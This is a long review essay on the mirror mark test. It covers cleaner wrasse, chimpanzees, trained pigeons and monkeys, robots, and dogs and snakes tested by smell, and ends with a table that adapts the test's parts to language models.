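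To test that possibility, researchers put pairs of fish in adjacent tanks with clear glass between them and marked both fish. Each fish had an injected mark and could see a parasite-like spot on its neighbor, but none of the six scraped in two hours. This counts against de Waal's idea that feeling a mark while seeing one is enough to cause scraping, and against Gallup's idea that scraping is a signal to another fish. The result isn't conclusive, because a neighbor shows its throat only when it happens to swim upward, whereas a reflection does so whenever the fish itself rises.

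Finally, the researchers moved the mirror. Rhesus monkeys that are used to a mirror become aggressive again if someone moves it to another side of the cage, but six wrasses stayed calm. Kohda and colleagues acknowledge that these fish might have come to know the fish in the mirror as a particular harmless individual.

### Photographs and body size

A photograph doesn't move, so a fish can't recognize itself in one by matching the image's movements to its own. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) photographed ten wrasses and combined their faces and bodies with those of strangers. Before the fish had seen a mirror, they attacked pictures of themselves about as often as pictures of strangers, roughly 25 times in five minutes. Kohda and colleagues counted attacks again after the fish had lived with a mirror and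 passed the mark test.

| | Own body | Stranger's body |
|---|---|---|
| **Own face** | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| **Stranger's face** | 19.0 | 20.2 |

The fish's response depended almost entirely on the face. Wrasses recognize other individuals by their faces, and these fish had evidently learned the face in the mirror. The researchers believe each fish had formed a mental image of its own face, but the attacks would also have stopped if the fish had come to see the face as a familiar companion's.

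The researchers tried to rule out this explanation with eight fish that had each got used to a neighbor in the next tank. Territorial fish tolerate a neighbor that stays in its place but attack it if it disappears and then comes back. After the neighbor had been gone for a day, a picture with its face drew about nine attacks, compared with 1.5 for a picture with the fish's own face and 17.5 for one with a stranger's face. However, the fish had seen the final neighbor for only a few days, but had lived with the mirror for months. A neighbor they had known for months might also have drawn fewer attacks.

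A photographic version of the mark test provides better evidence. The researchers showed eight fish a picture of themselves with a brown spot on the throat, and six scraped their own throats. None scraped when shown an unmarked picture of themselves or a marked picture of a familiar fish. Familiarity can't easily explain this, and fish that had never been injected could not have been reacting to the feel of a mark. But the numbers are small. One fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three of the six that passed scraped only once in an hour. The researchers also describe all eight as new to marks, yet the fish in their film of this behavior had passed the mirror test two months earlier with a mark that had since faded.

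Morin (2023), in *Self-awareness in fish?*, objected that the researchers had only inferred a mental image from counts of attacks and scrapes, and that some other mechanism might produce the same behavior. Even if the fish had such an image, he argued, it would be a tiny part of what psychologists call private self-awareness, which includes access to one's own emotions, goals and memories.

*Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* (Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether cleaner wrasses know how big they are. Larger wrasses usually win fights, so a fish that knows its own size should avoid bigger rivals. The researchers showed each of 15 fish pictures of strangers that were 10% larger than it, the same size, or 10% smaller. Eight of the fish were given a mirror. Before getting it, they threatened all three sizes about equally. After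 a week with it, they threatened the larger and same-sized strangers less than the smaller ones. The seven fish without a mirror stayed aggressive.

A partition prevented the fish from seeing the picture and the mirror at the same time, so they must have relied on some memory of size. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that a wrasse remembers its own body size and compares other fish against it. But each fish in the mirror group had also spent a week facing a reflection that was exactly its own size and returned every attack. It could have learned that fish this big are not worth fighting, without recognizing the reflection as itself. The researchers could have tested this by keeping each control fish next to a live wrasse of the same size.

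The eight fish also swam back and forth between the picture and the mirror, most often when the picture showed a larger rival. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret these trips as a fish checking its own size before deciding whether to attack. They doubt that the fish were just fleeing, because the fish kept returning to the picture. The trips are hard to explain if the mirror meant nothing to the fish, but the fish may have taken the reflection for a second rival and compared the two.

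### Does speed rule out learning?

In the experiment that led the Osaka group to its strongest claim, and its most recent, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025, *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*) marked nine wrasses that had never seen a mirror, then uncovered a mirror the next morning. Seven attacked the reflection, typically for eight or nine minutes, and then kept their distance for a while. All nine later approached the mirror, lined themselves up with it and seemed to gaze at the image. Six scraped their throats within two hours, the quickest after about half an hour. A seventh did so later, and two never did.

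Sogawa and colleagues argue that associative learning can't happen this fast. They conclude that the fish must have been self-aware before they saw the mirror, and call this the first direct evidence of such awareness in a nonhuman animal. They compare the fish to people with no experience of mirrors, who recognize themselves within minutes.

However, a cleaner wrasse has many chances to learn from its reflection in half an hour. It can see almost all the way around itself, so in a 45-centimeter tank its reflection is nearly always in view. If the fish makes one noticeable turn every ten seconds, it will see its reflection match about 180 of its movements in 30 minutes.

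Far fewer movements would be enough to distinguish a reflection from another fish. Suppose a reflection always matches the wrasse's movement, while another fish would match it by chance with probability *q*. After *n* matching movements, the evidence favors a reflection by a factor of (1/*q*)ⁿ. Even if *q* is as high as one half, ten movements favor a reflection by a factor of 1,024. Sogawa and colleagues counted between 5 and 46 apparent tests of the mirror per fish, with a median of 10. This calculation doesn't show how quickly a wrasse can use the information, but Kohda and colleagues (2023) list long-term memory after a single trial among the species' abilities.

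The fish also had little to learn. Monkeys that learned to touch marks on their faces needed thousands of rewarded trials, but wrasses scrape themselves without training. In the 2019 study, fish scraped more at brown marks on their sides, which they could see directly. At the mirror, a fish only had to learn that a place on the image's throat corresponds to a place on its own. That could be body-contingency learning, which requires no concept of self. The fish must already have had some representation of its body to make the match, but Kohda and colleagues wrote in 2022 that any moving animal needs one to avoid bumping into things. People with a self-concept recognize themselves quickly, but an animal could respond quickly without having one.

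The Osaka group interpreted fast scraping differently in 2022, when it ran almost the same experiment on nine fish that were new to mirrors. Five scraped within two hours. Gallup and Anderson had held that such animals should not pass, because they have had no chance to work out whose image they are seeing. Kohda and colleagues therefore predicted less scraping than in experienced fish, and found 0.44 scrapes an hour, compared with 2.36. They wrote that the early scraping could count for or against self-recognition, and that strong conclusions were premature. They also noted that Gallup had watched his inexperienced chimpanzees at the mirror for only 30 minutes, so nobody knows how they would have behaved later. The 2025 experiment added detailed timings, but these don't show why early scraping should now count only in favor of self-recognition.

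Sogawa and colleagues also reclassified some of the earlier evidence. In the new experiment, the dashing and other odd movements appeared only after fish had scraped their throats, so the fish could not have used them to identify the image. The researchers now call these movements "mirror-exploring" and use "contingency testing" for the gazing and lining up that happen earlier. The change may well be correct, but the sequence of stages in the 2019 and 2022 studies was supposed to show that the fish developed self-recognition in the same way as chimpanzees, and that similarity now looks weaker.

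The controls were also limited, because the researchers filmed the marked fish for only 20 minutes each before uncovering the mirror, or three hours in total for nine fish. If the fish had been scraping at random at the 2022 rate of 0.44 times an hour, the chance of seeing no scrapes in that time would have been about one in four. The 28 hours without scraping in the 2022 study make random scraping an unlikely explanation, but a second group with brown marks and a covered mirror would have tested it directly.

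On the third and fourth days, three fish picked up pieces of shrimp, carried them 10 to 25 centimeters upward and dropped them beside the mirror, then followed them down while touching the glass with their mouths. Nobody had reported this behavior in the species before. Sogawa and colleagues suggest that the fish were testing how the reflection of something other than themselves behaves. According to AlphaGalileo's *Cleaner fish show intelligence typical of mammals*, a press release on the study, this strengthens the case that the wrasses' behavior is more than confusion or learned association. The behavior does suggest curiosity about the mirror, but a fish can learn how a mirror reflects shrimp without recognizing its own reflection. As a control, the researchers filmed five other fish with shrimp and no mirror for two hours, which is short for a behavior that took three days to appear.

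Sogawa and colleagues infer that self-awareness is at least as old as the bony fishes, which arose about 450 million years ago, and is probably widespread among vertebrates. They reject both de Waal's gradualism and the idea that self-awareness first appeared in apes. They think that pigs, rhesus monkeys and other animals that can use mirrors but fail the mark test probably do recognize themselves. These conclusions all depend on the claim that the fish were self-aware before they saw a mirror, but passing the mark test quickly does not establish that.

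### Has another laboratory repeated the result?

As of early December 2026, no laboratory outside the original collaboration appears to have published a replication. Kohda's laboratory in Osaka ran all five studies. Researchers from the Max Planck Society in Germany and the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland have been co-authors, but they did not repeat the experiments independently. There also seems to be no published experimental reply to the 2025 study.

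Other researchers remain cautious. Mildener and colleagues' May 2026 paper on belugas lists the cleaner wrasse among the species with evidence of self-recognition, but only "to some extent". *Putzerlippfisch erkennt sich im Spiegel*, a late November 2026 article in the Swiss magazine Tierwelt, also treats the question as open.

The Osaka group has good evidence that its fish use a mirror to locate a parasite-like spot on their own throats. The results with marked neighbors and marked photographs are particularly hard to explain if the fish think they are looking at another wrasse. But the evidence depends on one group's injections, tanks and judgments of what counts as a throat scrape. In the 2022 study, for example, members of the team counted the scrapes and Kohda checked them. An outside researcher blindly scored only a sample of the videos, and for a different behavior. The narrow confidence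 interval accounts for chance differences between fish, but not for an error common to all the experiments. Another laboratory could check for such an error by repeating the marked-photograph test with fish that have never been injected, and having observers count the scrapes without knowing which picture each fish saw.

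## Does passing require a self-concept?

Some chimpanzees seem to use a mirror to find a mark on their own bodies, and the Osaka group argues that its fish do too. Gallup inferred that an animal that does this must have a self-concept. His critics think it could do it with much less, such as a sense of how the image changes when its body moves. Several groups have tested this by producing the behavior in pigeons, monkeys and robots whose learning they controlled.

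### Gallup's argument

Gallup argues that an animal that touches its own brow after seeing a mark there in the mirror has identified the image as itself, and that no animal can do this unless it already has some idea of who it is. He concludes that a chimpanzee has a self-concept before it ever sees a mirror. The psychologists Epstein and Koerner (1986), who reject this argument in *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons*, quote Gallup as writing that a mirror is "a means of mapping what the chimpanzee already knows". Gallup thinks monkeys lack the mental category they would need to make sense of their own reflections, however good they are at using mirrors for other purposes.

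By 1982 Gallup had extended the argument to other minds, reasoning that someone who can think about her own experiences can use them to guess at other people's. If she has worn a blindfold, for example, she knows that a person wearing one can't see. Gallup therefore expected species to deceive, sympathize and keep track of what others know if and only if they recognize themselves in mirrors.

The weak point is the claim that the animal identifies the image *as itself*. When a chimpanzee looks at a mirror and touches its brow, the touch would look the same if the animal were only using the image to guide its hand.

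Epstein and Koerner also accuse Gallup of arguing in a circle, because he infers a self-concept from behavior at the mirror and then uses it to explain that behavior. They compare this to explaining a liquid's slow flow by its viscosity, when viscosity is just a name for slow flow. The charge is unfair because Gallup's theory has some consequences beyond the mirror.

Gallup and his co-workers gave mirrors to three chimpanzees raised in isolation, and none showed self-recognition. They then housed two of them together for three months. Both began to show signs of recognizing themselves, while the one that stayed alone still did not. This is better evidence than a comparison between isolated and wild-born chimpanzees, because the same two animals changed. Epstein and Koerner reply that isolation makes chimpanzees anxious, and that an anxious animal is slow to learn how a mirror works. An isolated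 chimpanzee also has no experience of how others normally behave, so it has no reason to find it odd that the reflection copies its movements. Three animals are too few to choose between these explanations and Gallup's.

Tests of the predictions about other minds have had mixed results. Povinelli and Eddy (1996), in *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing*, found that chimpanzees who could beg for food from either of two people begged about as often from one with a bucket over her head as from one who could see them. But Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, found that low-ranking chimpanzees went for food that a dominant rival couldn't see. Even if chimpanzees do know what others see, that knowledge may not come from the same source as self-recognition.

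Age differences are also a problem for Gallup's theory. In Povinelli's survey, chimpanzees explored themselves at the mirror increasingly until about age 15, then much less. Heyes questions whether they would acquire a self-concept as they grow up and promptly lose it as adults. Older chimpanzees probably lose interest in mirrors instead. That explanation reconciles the finding with Gallup's theory, but it also means that behavior at a mirror depends on curiosity as well as on any self-concept.

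### The anesthesia objection

Heyes argued in 1994 that nobody had shown that chimpanzees use mirrors to inspect their bodies. She proposed instead that chimpanzees often touch their faces anyway, and that Gallup's did so more when the mirror was present because the anesthetic was wearing off.

Measured rates of face touching make this more plausible. Heyes cites a 1984 study in which chimpanzees touched their faces about six times in five minutes. At that rate, four fully alert chimpanzees would touch their faces nearly 150 times during the half hour that Gallup's animals spent with the mirror. Gallup reported 25 or so touches to a marked brow or ear, which would be about one in six of that total. Monkeys in the same 1984 study touched their faces only 0.3 times in five minutes, which could explain why they never passed. Gallup and a co-worker disputed the monkey figure after counting about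 four touches in five minutes, but they had watched different species in different conditions.

Other laboratories found much smaller effects than Gallup's. Thirty chimpanzees in one of Povinelli's experiments touched their marks an average of 2.5 times in half an hour without a mirror and 3.9 times with one. In a 1991 study by Swartz and Evans, only one of 11 chimpanzees touched its marks more with the mirror, and the group's average fell slightly. But averages are a poor guide if only some chimpanzees recognize themselves. The total increase in Povinelli's experiment was about 42 touches, which a few chimpanzees could have made.

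The obvious check is to mark apes without an anesthetic. In 1986 a researcher marked a chimpanzee and an orangutan while they slept, and did not find that they touched the marks more with a mirror than without one. Gallup and colleagues answered that both were too young to pass. Heyes was not persuaded, because she had found no reliable relationship between age and success in mark tests of 38 chimpanzees. Gallup and colleagues also cited four studies in which apes had apparently passed without an anesthetic. According to Heyes, the animals in three of these could have detected the marks without a mirror, and the fourth study gave no numbers.

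Gallup and colleagues (1995), in *Further reflections on self-recognition in primates*, dismissed Heyes's critique as without merit. If recovery from anesthesia causes the extra touches, they should fall on marked and unmarked skin alike, whereas they should fall mainly on the marks if the chimpanzees see the marks in the mirror. Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues (1997) gave a better answer to Heyes in *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors*, reporting chimpanzee data that falsified the central predictions of her account and confirmed those of self-recognition.

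Gallup was a co-author, so this was not an independent test, but other evidence also casts doubt on the anesthesia explanation. Chimpanzees begin inspecting themselves at the mirror days before anyone anesthetizes them. De Waal writes that on sunny days they often use his sunglasses as mirrors, opening their mouths and feeling their teeth while they watch the reflection.

Heyes gives little weight to such reports, because an observer can see that a chimpanzee is facing a mirror but not that it is using the reflection. In a 1996 reply to the psychologist Robert Mitchell, Heyes asked researchers to count the same behavior in front of a non-reflecting surface. That is reasonable for a chimpanzee that picks its teeth near a wall mirror, but one that holds its open mouth up to a pair of sunglasses is probably looking at its reflection.

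### What an animal needs to know about itself

Heyes also argued, independently of the anesthesia problem, that even a perfect demonstration would not imply a self-concept. In her account, an animal inspecting itself at a mirror is using "novel, displaced visual feedback" to guide its movements. An animal normally sees its hand where the hand is, but a mirror shows it somewhere else, so the animal has to learn how the image relates to the hand's real position.

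A person learning to use a computer mouse does something similar. She moves her hand across a desk, watches an arrow move up a screen, and soon stops thinking about how the two are related. In a 1985 experiment mentioned by de Waal, chimpanzees did this with closed-circuit television, finding hidden food by watching their own hand on the screen.

In body-contingency learning, an animal learns that what it sees changes in step with what it does or feels. According to Heyes, the only thing it has to know about itself is that its body is separate from everything else, so that it can tell sensations caused by its own body from those caused by other things. It doesn't need to understand that the mirror image represents its body, or think about why the mirror is useful.

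If noticing that a mirror image moves in step with one's own body were enough to pass the mark test, many more animals and children would pass. Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of intermodal proprioceptive visual contingency*, suggested that infants might identify images of themselves by the perfect match between felt and seen movement. Five-month-olds can detect such a match, more than a year before most children pass the test. Anderson and Gallup describe capuchin monkeys that could tell live video of themselves from video delayed by one second but showed no sign of self-recognition.

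Rhesus monkeys also have some sense of what they control. University at Buffalo's *Rhesus Monkeys Have a Form of Self Awareness* (2011) describes an experiment in which four monkeys and 40 students moved a cursor with a joystick while another cursor partly copied their movements. Both groups then had to pick out the cursor they had moved, and the monkeys could do it. Schardt's *Pigeons Recognize Selves--and Great Art* (2008) reports that trained pigeons can tell live video of themselves from a recording, even when the live picture lags by five to seven seconds. Three-year-old children, who have self-concepts, do worse than the pigeons at such tasks.

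Heyes accepts that detecting the contingency isn't enough to pass. She claimed only that passing requires no other self-knowledge. The animal might also have to stay calm at the mirror, look for long enough and learn how positions in the reflection correspond to positions on its body. A species could fail the test for lack of any of these, so it's hard to refute her account by pointing to species that fail.

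Mitchell proposed that apes can match how a movement feels to how it looks, as well as detect when the two coincide. People use this ability when they raise an arm with their eyes shut and know roughly what it would look like. An animal that has it could notice that a mirror image has the posture it feels itself to have, and work out that the image shows its own body. The joystick task doesn't require this ability, because the cursor moves with the monkey's hand but doesn't look like a hand. Imitation does require it, because the imitator has to match a movement it mostly feels to one it sees. Mitchell's account therefore predicts that good imitators should do well on mirror tests. Heyes considers the account no less speculative than the self-concept it is meant to replace.

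Povinelli says in *Mirror, Mirror, On The Wall* that he at first accepted the 1970 experiment as evidence that chimpanzees have a self-concept, but he has since changed his mind. He now proposes that a chimpanzee sees the mirror image as an odd entity that it can control. In his account, the chimpanzee learns that whatever happens to this entity also happens to its own body, so it can use the entity to look at its teeth or find red dye on its brow without having to think of itself as someone with a past and a mind.

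On this view the chimpanzee does need a good representation of its own body and movements. Povinelli and the anthropologist John Cant developed an evolutionary explanation for this, which gave Discover's *The Tarzan Syndrome* its name. A heavy ape can't run along branches as a monkey does, because branches bend or break under it. It has to plan how to spread its weight as it clambers from tree to tree, and to do that it must represent its body as something it can move deliberately. The theory explains why great apes pass and monkeys fail, but it doesn't explain why magpies or fish pass, if their passes are genuine.

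Povinelli's position is closer to Gallup's than it seems. A chimpanzee that uses a mirror to discover a mark on its brow has added information to a representation of its body. Whether that amounts to a self-concept depends on whether representing one's body means representing oneself as an individual. Heyes disagrees with Gallup more deeply, because she thinks the animal could use the mirror without representing any relation between the image and its body.

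### Trained pigeons

In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviorist of the time, tried to produce a pass without a self-concept. They reasoned that an animal needs two habits to pass: touching spots on its own body, and using reflections to find things. Chimpanzees and children have both habits by the time they pass. Pigeons have neither, so the experimenters could teach each habit separately and see whether the birds would combine them. Epstein and Koerner describe how they trained three pigeons over ten days:

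1. With no mirror present, they stuck blue dots one at a time on parts of the pigeon's body that it could see, and gave it food for pecking them.
2. They added a mirror and rewarded the pigeon for pecking blue dots on the walls and floor of its box.
3. They flashed the dots only briefly, and rewarded pecks at the place where a dot had been.
4. They flashed a dot only when the pigeon was facing the mirror, so that it had to see the reflection, turn around and peck the right place.

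Each pigeon spent less than 15 hours with the mirror and never saw a dot on its own body in it. For the test, the experimenters stuck a dot on each bird's breast and put a white bib around its neck. When the pigeon stood upright, it could just see the dot in the mirror, but when it lowered its head to look directly, the bib covered the dot. None of the birds pecked at the dot during three minutes without the mirror. Within seconds of seeing the mirror, they began to bob and peck toward the place on the bib that hid the dot. Three observers scoring videotapes counted 29 such pecks by the three birds in three minutes, although the birds got no food for them.

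The controls were limited. Only one bird faced the mirror wearing the bib but no dot, and it made no such pecks in five minutes. Still, 29 pecks with the mirror and none without is a large difference, and the birds did not peck at the walls or floor, where pecking had previously earned them food.

Gallup's comparison of this experiment to teaching people the answers to an IQ test is slightly unfair, because the pigeons learned each half of the task but nobody rewarded them for putting the halves together. His other objection, that the pigeons used the mirror only to find blue dots, is stronger.

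The pigeon experiment has been replicated, contrary to de Waal's 2019 claim that it had "proven impossible to replicate". The psychologist Carl Cheney reported in 1984 that all four of his pigeons had succeeded, and Uchino and Watanabe repeated the result in *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited* (2014). Other attempts failed. *Sneaking a peek* (2017) lists one from 1982 and two more by Thompson and Contie. In the 1982 attempt, the researchers had two pigeons and gave up on one after nearly a year of training. Epstein and Koerner blame the training method.

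Nautilus' *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness?* (2014) quotes Onur Güntürkün, a co-author of the magpie study, who thought Uchino and Watanabe had done at least as well as Skinner's team. Neither he nor Uchino and Watanabe considered the pigeons self-aware. De Waal told Nautilus that you can also train a bear to dance.

Epstein and Koerner object to the contrast between trained pigeons and untrained chimpanzees, because animals learn constantly without a teacher. They suggest how a chimpanzee might learn to use a mirror on its own. While picking its teeth in front of a mirror, it might see the reflected hand move and then feel a bit of food come loose. Movements guided by the image would work better than other movements, so the chimpanzee would gradually come to rely on the image. Monkeys may not learn this because they move too fast or because they never stop threatening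 the reflection as if it were a stranger. This explanation is plausible, but Epstein and Koerner do not test it. They predict that a close study of videotapes would show such episodes.

### Trained monkeys

Rhesus monkeys are harder for Gallup to explain than pigeons, because some trained monkeys later used mirrors in ways nobody had taught them.

Neng Gong's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published the first of two experiments in 2015. According to Live Science's *Can Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in the Mirror?*, the researchers sat monkeys in front of a mirror and shone a laser strong enough to irritate the skin onto their faces. The monkeys learned to touch the spot. After two to five weeks of training, they also touched an odorless dye mark and a weak laser spot that they couldn't feel.

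In their home cages, five of the seven trained monkeys touched marks at the mirror and then looked at or sniffed their fingers. They also used the mirror to inspect body parts they couldn't normally see. Four monkeys that had become used to the mirror without this training did none of these things.

De Waal dismisses the result. The monkeys needed thousands of rewarded trials, and afterwards they touched marks wherever they saw them, including on walls and on other monkeys. He compares them to a monkey taught to type a line of Shakespeare. A habit of touching spots would explain why the monkeys reached for the marks, but not why they reached for their own faces instead of the glass when they saw a spot in the mirror. The laser training is the likely reason for that. A monkey that repeatedly feels a sting on its left cheek while seeing a light on the left cheek of the image can learn which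 part of the image matches which part of its face.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys*, therefore used training that involved neither irritation nor the face. They fixed a monkey's head in place in front of a mirror and taught it to touch a laser spot that was on a board beside it and visible only in the mirror. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2017) describes this as training the monkeys only to use the mirror as an instrument. To succeed, a monkey had to learn precisely how a position in the mirror relates to the felt position of its hand.

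After several weeks, the researchers moved the spot to the monkeys' faces. All three monkeys touched it, although nobody had trained them to touch their faces. They also passed the standard mark test with dye and used a mirror in their home cages to explore their own bodies.

This design resembles the second half of the pigeons' training. The monkeys didn't need the first half, which taught the pigeons to touch their own bodies, because monkeys groom themselves anyway. They also used the mirror to look at things other than marks, which Gallup faulted the pigeons for not doing.

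Gong told Live Science that the monkey's brain has the "hardware" for self-recognition but needs training to acquire the "software." The Chinese Academy of Sciences similarly suggests that animals may fail the mark test because they can't link what they see in a mirror to what they feel, not because they lack a sense of their own bodies. An outside researcher quoted in Popular Science's *The test used to see if animals are self-aware* thinks so much training may have taught the monkeys how mirrors work without changing their sense of self.

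Monkeys that pass after training are a problem for Gallup's theory, because a few weeks of touching a board probably did not give them a self-concept. If they already had one, the failure of untrained monkeys is no evidence that those monkeys lack one. If they still had none, they passed without it. Gallup could deny that a trained pass is genuine, but he would then need a reason other than the training to think that the monkeys, which inspected themselves in their home cages without reward, were doing something different from chimpanzees.

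Rewards may not be necessary either. *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* describes a Japanese macaque that sat in front of a full-length mirror while an experimenter gently touched her and moved her limbs. The experimenter never rewarded her for touching herself. After two weeks, she touched laser spots and groomed parts of her body that she could see only in the mirror. The study had only one animal and no untrained monkey for comparison, so the result mainly supports the idea that linking sight with touch is what monkeys lack.

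The rhesus monkeys with blocks screwed to their skulls may have had an accidental version of this training. Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010) reported in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* that these monkeys inspected themselves in the mirror but still failed the ordinary mark test. Touch seems to help human babies too. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch*, babies prompted to touch their own faces recognized themselves earlier than other babies. So a history of linking sight with touch isn't enough reason to dismiss a pass.

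### Robots at the mirror

Training may have brought out a self-concept that monkeys already had, but the builders of a robot know what they put into it. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026), which tests vision-language agents at simulated mirrors, distinguishes those general-purpose models from robots that engineers have built specifically to recognize themselves. Some of these robots match their own movements to what they see, and others reason in words.

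*Using probabilistic reasoning over time to self-recognize* (Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati, 2009) describes a robot of the first type, which had a camera and a movable arm but no information about its appearance. The robot moved its arm for four minutes and learned how motion in the camera image related to its motor commands. It then compared three hypotheses for every object in view: that the object was part of the robot, another agent, or inanimate.

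A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a program works. At each moment *t*, the robot either moves its arm or keeps it still (*m*ₜ), and it sees the object either moving or still (*o*ₜ). It scores each hypothesis *H* by multiplying the probabilities of everything it has seen:

P(*H* | data) ∝ P(*H*) × P(*o*₁ | *m*₁, *H*) × P(*o*₂ | *m*₂, *H*) × …

Suppose an object belonging to the robot matches the robot's arm, moving or staying still with it, 95% of the time. An inanimate object is still 95% of the time and seems to move in the other 5% because of camera noise. Another agent moves half the time, whatever the robot does. The robot watches three objects for ten moments and moves its arm in five of them. Its reflection moves whenever the arm does. An experimenter also moves in five moments, but matches the arm in only six of the ten. A chair stays still throughout. The table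 gives the probability of each sequence under each hypothesis.

| Object | Self | Another agent | Inanimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0000002 |
| Experimenter | 0.000005 | 0.001 | 0.0000002 |
| Chair | 0.0000002 | 0.001 | 0.6 |

If the robot initially treats the hypotheses as equally likely, it now calculates a 99.8% probability that the reflection is itself and a 99.5% probability that the experimenter is another agent. Each match multiplies the odds of "self" over "another agent" by 1.9, and each mismatch divides them by ten. A mismatch therefore cancels more than three matches, so a person can't easily fool the program by copying the robot a little late.

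Gold and Scassellati's program is more realistic. For example, it accounts for the tendency of moving people to keep moving. In 20 experiments, their robot recognized its mirror image and classified a nearby experimenter as another agent. They also had a person imitate the robot. After a minute of imitation, the robot still classified the person as another agent if it had watched them move for as little as five seconds beforehand.

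However, a perfect mimic who started copying at once would count as "self", and so would a puppet wired to the robot's arm. In this program, "self" means only "moves when I send a command". This is close to Povinelli's odd entity, and the program shows that a system can tell its reflection from other agents by body-contingency learning alone.

That robot did not take a mark test, but *Robot in the Mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes one that did. A small humanoid robot first learned what its face normally looks like. When the researchers put a mark on its face, the program detected the difference between the expected image and the actual one, then used a learned mapping from face positions to arm positions to reach for the mark. Comparing the images and reaching for the difference is enough to produce the behavior, with no further idea of whose face it is.

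Other robots say what they have recognized. Pipitone and Chella (2021), in *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech*, gave a robot a program for talking to itself about what it perceives. The program turns camera and motor signals into symbols, asks and answers questions about them, and infers whether the robot in the mirror is itself. It uses words like "me", but the researchers supplied the vocabulary and the rules of inference, so the words don't show that this robot has a richer self-concept than the robot that compared three hypotheses.

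### How far these cases go

The robots show that passing doesn't strictly require a self-concept, and the pigeons make it likely that the same is true of living animals. Epstein and Koerner say that their experiment will convince nobody that pigeons have a self-concept, and their critics agree. The evidence from the monkeys is less clear, since they may have had some relevant sense of self all along.

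A pass can still be evidence of a self-concept, even if it isn't proof. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely an animal with a self-concept is to pass than one without. Good training makes both likely to pass, so a pass by a trained pigeon is almost no evidence that it has a self-concept.

A pass by an untrained chimpanzee is stronger evidence of a self-concept if chimpanzees rarely pass through ordinary learning alone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chimpanzee has a self-concept, and that half of chimpanzees with one would pass. If only 5% of those without one would pass, a pass raises the probability of a self-concept to 91%. If 40% would, a pass raises it only to 56%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and we can't learn it from experiments on pigeons.

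Unlike pigeons and monkeys, chimpanzees learn to use a mirror within days and without food rewards, so they have something those animals lack. It could be a self-concept, or it could be a talent for connecting what they see with what they feel, perhaps helped by slow movements and a liking for picking at their own bodies. Epstein and Koerner call their experiments "plausibility proofs" and write that it would be folly to assume that a history that produced a behavior in pigeons must also have produced it in chimpanzees or children.

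## What could serve as the mirror and the mark for a language model?

A language model has no face to mark with dye, and a text-only model can't see a mirror. To give a language model the mark test, researchers need substitutes for both the mirror and the mark. Researchers who study animals that rely on smell have already faced this problem.

### A mirror made of smell

Dogs can use a mirror to find food but show little interest in examining themselves in it. They learn about each other mainly by sniffing, often at urine, so in *Smelling themselves* (2017) the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz used a dog's own urine as the image and an added odor as the mark. She set out two samples at a time in small tins, with a tin of water between them, and gave the dog 30 seconds to sniff. Neither the owner nor the experimenter knew which tin held what.

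In the first experiment, with 36 dogs, the mark was spleen tissue from a dead dog with cancer. The dogs sniffed their own urine longer with the tissue than without it. But they didn't sniff the tissue alone for significantly less time than the marked urine, so they may just have found diseased tissue interesting. Horowitz tried again with 12 dogs and anise oil, and these dogs sniffed the marked urine longer than plain urine or anise in water. She told the science journalist Ed Yong that a red mark isn't interesting in itself, only when it is on oneself.

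A dog may also sniff a changed smell because it is new. Horowitz replies that a general interest in new smells is an unlikely explanation, because the anise drew less attention by itself. But a dog might be just as curious if the dog it lives with suddenly smelled of anise. Horowitz suggests testing this with marked urine from a household companion. Dogs might respond to that sample as they do to their own marked urine, since the 13 dogs given a companion's plain urine in her first experiment sniffed it about as long as their own. The marked sample in the second experiment was also the only one that combined two smells.

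Another objection is that the dogs investigated the tin and not themselves. Cazzolla Gatti, in *How neglecting original scientific research and claiming for (re)discovering brings us back*, quotes Gallup and Anderson as arguing that a dog that knew where the odor came from should then have smelled its own body. He says he had reported such behavior in an earlier sniff test. The objection is fair even though the dogs would have found no anise on themselves, because cleaner fish that saw a marked photograph scraped their own throats when the mark was only on the picture.

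Freiburger, Miller and Skinner (2024), in *Olfactory self recognition in two species of snake*, added the control that the dog tests lacked. They collected scent from 36 gartersnakes and 18 ball pythons by wiping their bellies with cotton pads, used olive oil as the mark, and counted tongue flicks, which snakes use to pick up chemical traces. The gartersnakes made more long flicks toward their own scent with oil than toward their own scent alone, the oil alone, or a familiar snake's scent with oil. For the last comparison, the data were 156 times as likely if the snakes had a preference as if they had none. The pythons showed no preference.

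This makes novelty a poor explanation for the gartersnakes' behavior, but familiarity could still matter. A snake is around its own scent all the time, while the "familiar" snake was from a different source and had met it in earlier experiments. The snake might notice a change in its own scent more easily because it knows that scent better. The effect also appeared only in long tongue flicks, not in short ones or in time spent near the pads.

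### Finding the parts in a language model

Horowitz divides the mark test into a stimulus, the medium in which the animal encounters it, and the animal's means of investigating it. These three parts, along with the test's controls, have rough counterparts in a test for language models.

| Part of the test | Chimpanzee | Dog | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Its face | Its body odor | Text it has written, or its policy |
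| Mirror | A glass mirror | Urine in a tin | A copy of its output, returned as input |
| Mark | Red dye | Anise oil | A passage that someone else has changed |
| Sham mark | Solvent without dye | Plain urine | A passage rewritten in the model's own style |
| Baseline without a mirror | Touches to the brow with no mirror | Sniffing at anise in water | Claims of authorship when none of the text is its own |
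| Response | Touching the brow | Sniffing for longer | Pointing out the text or the change |

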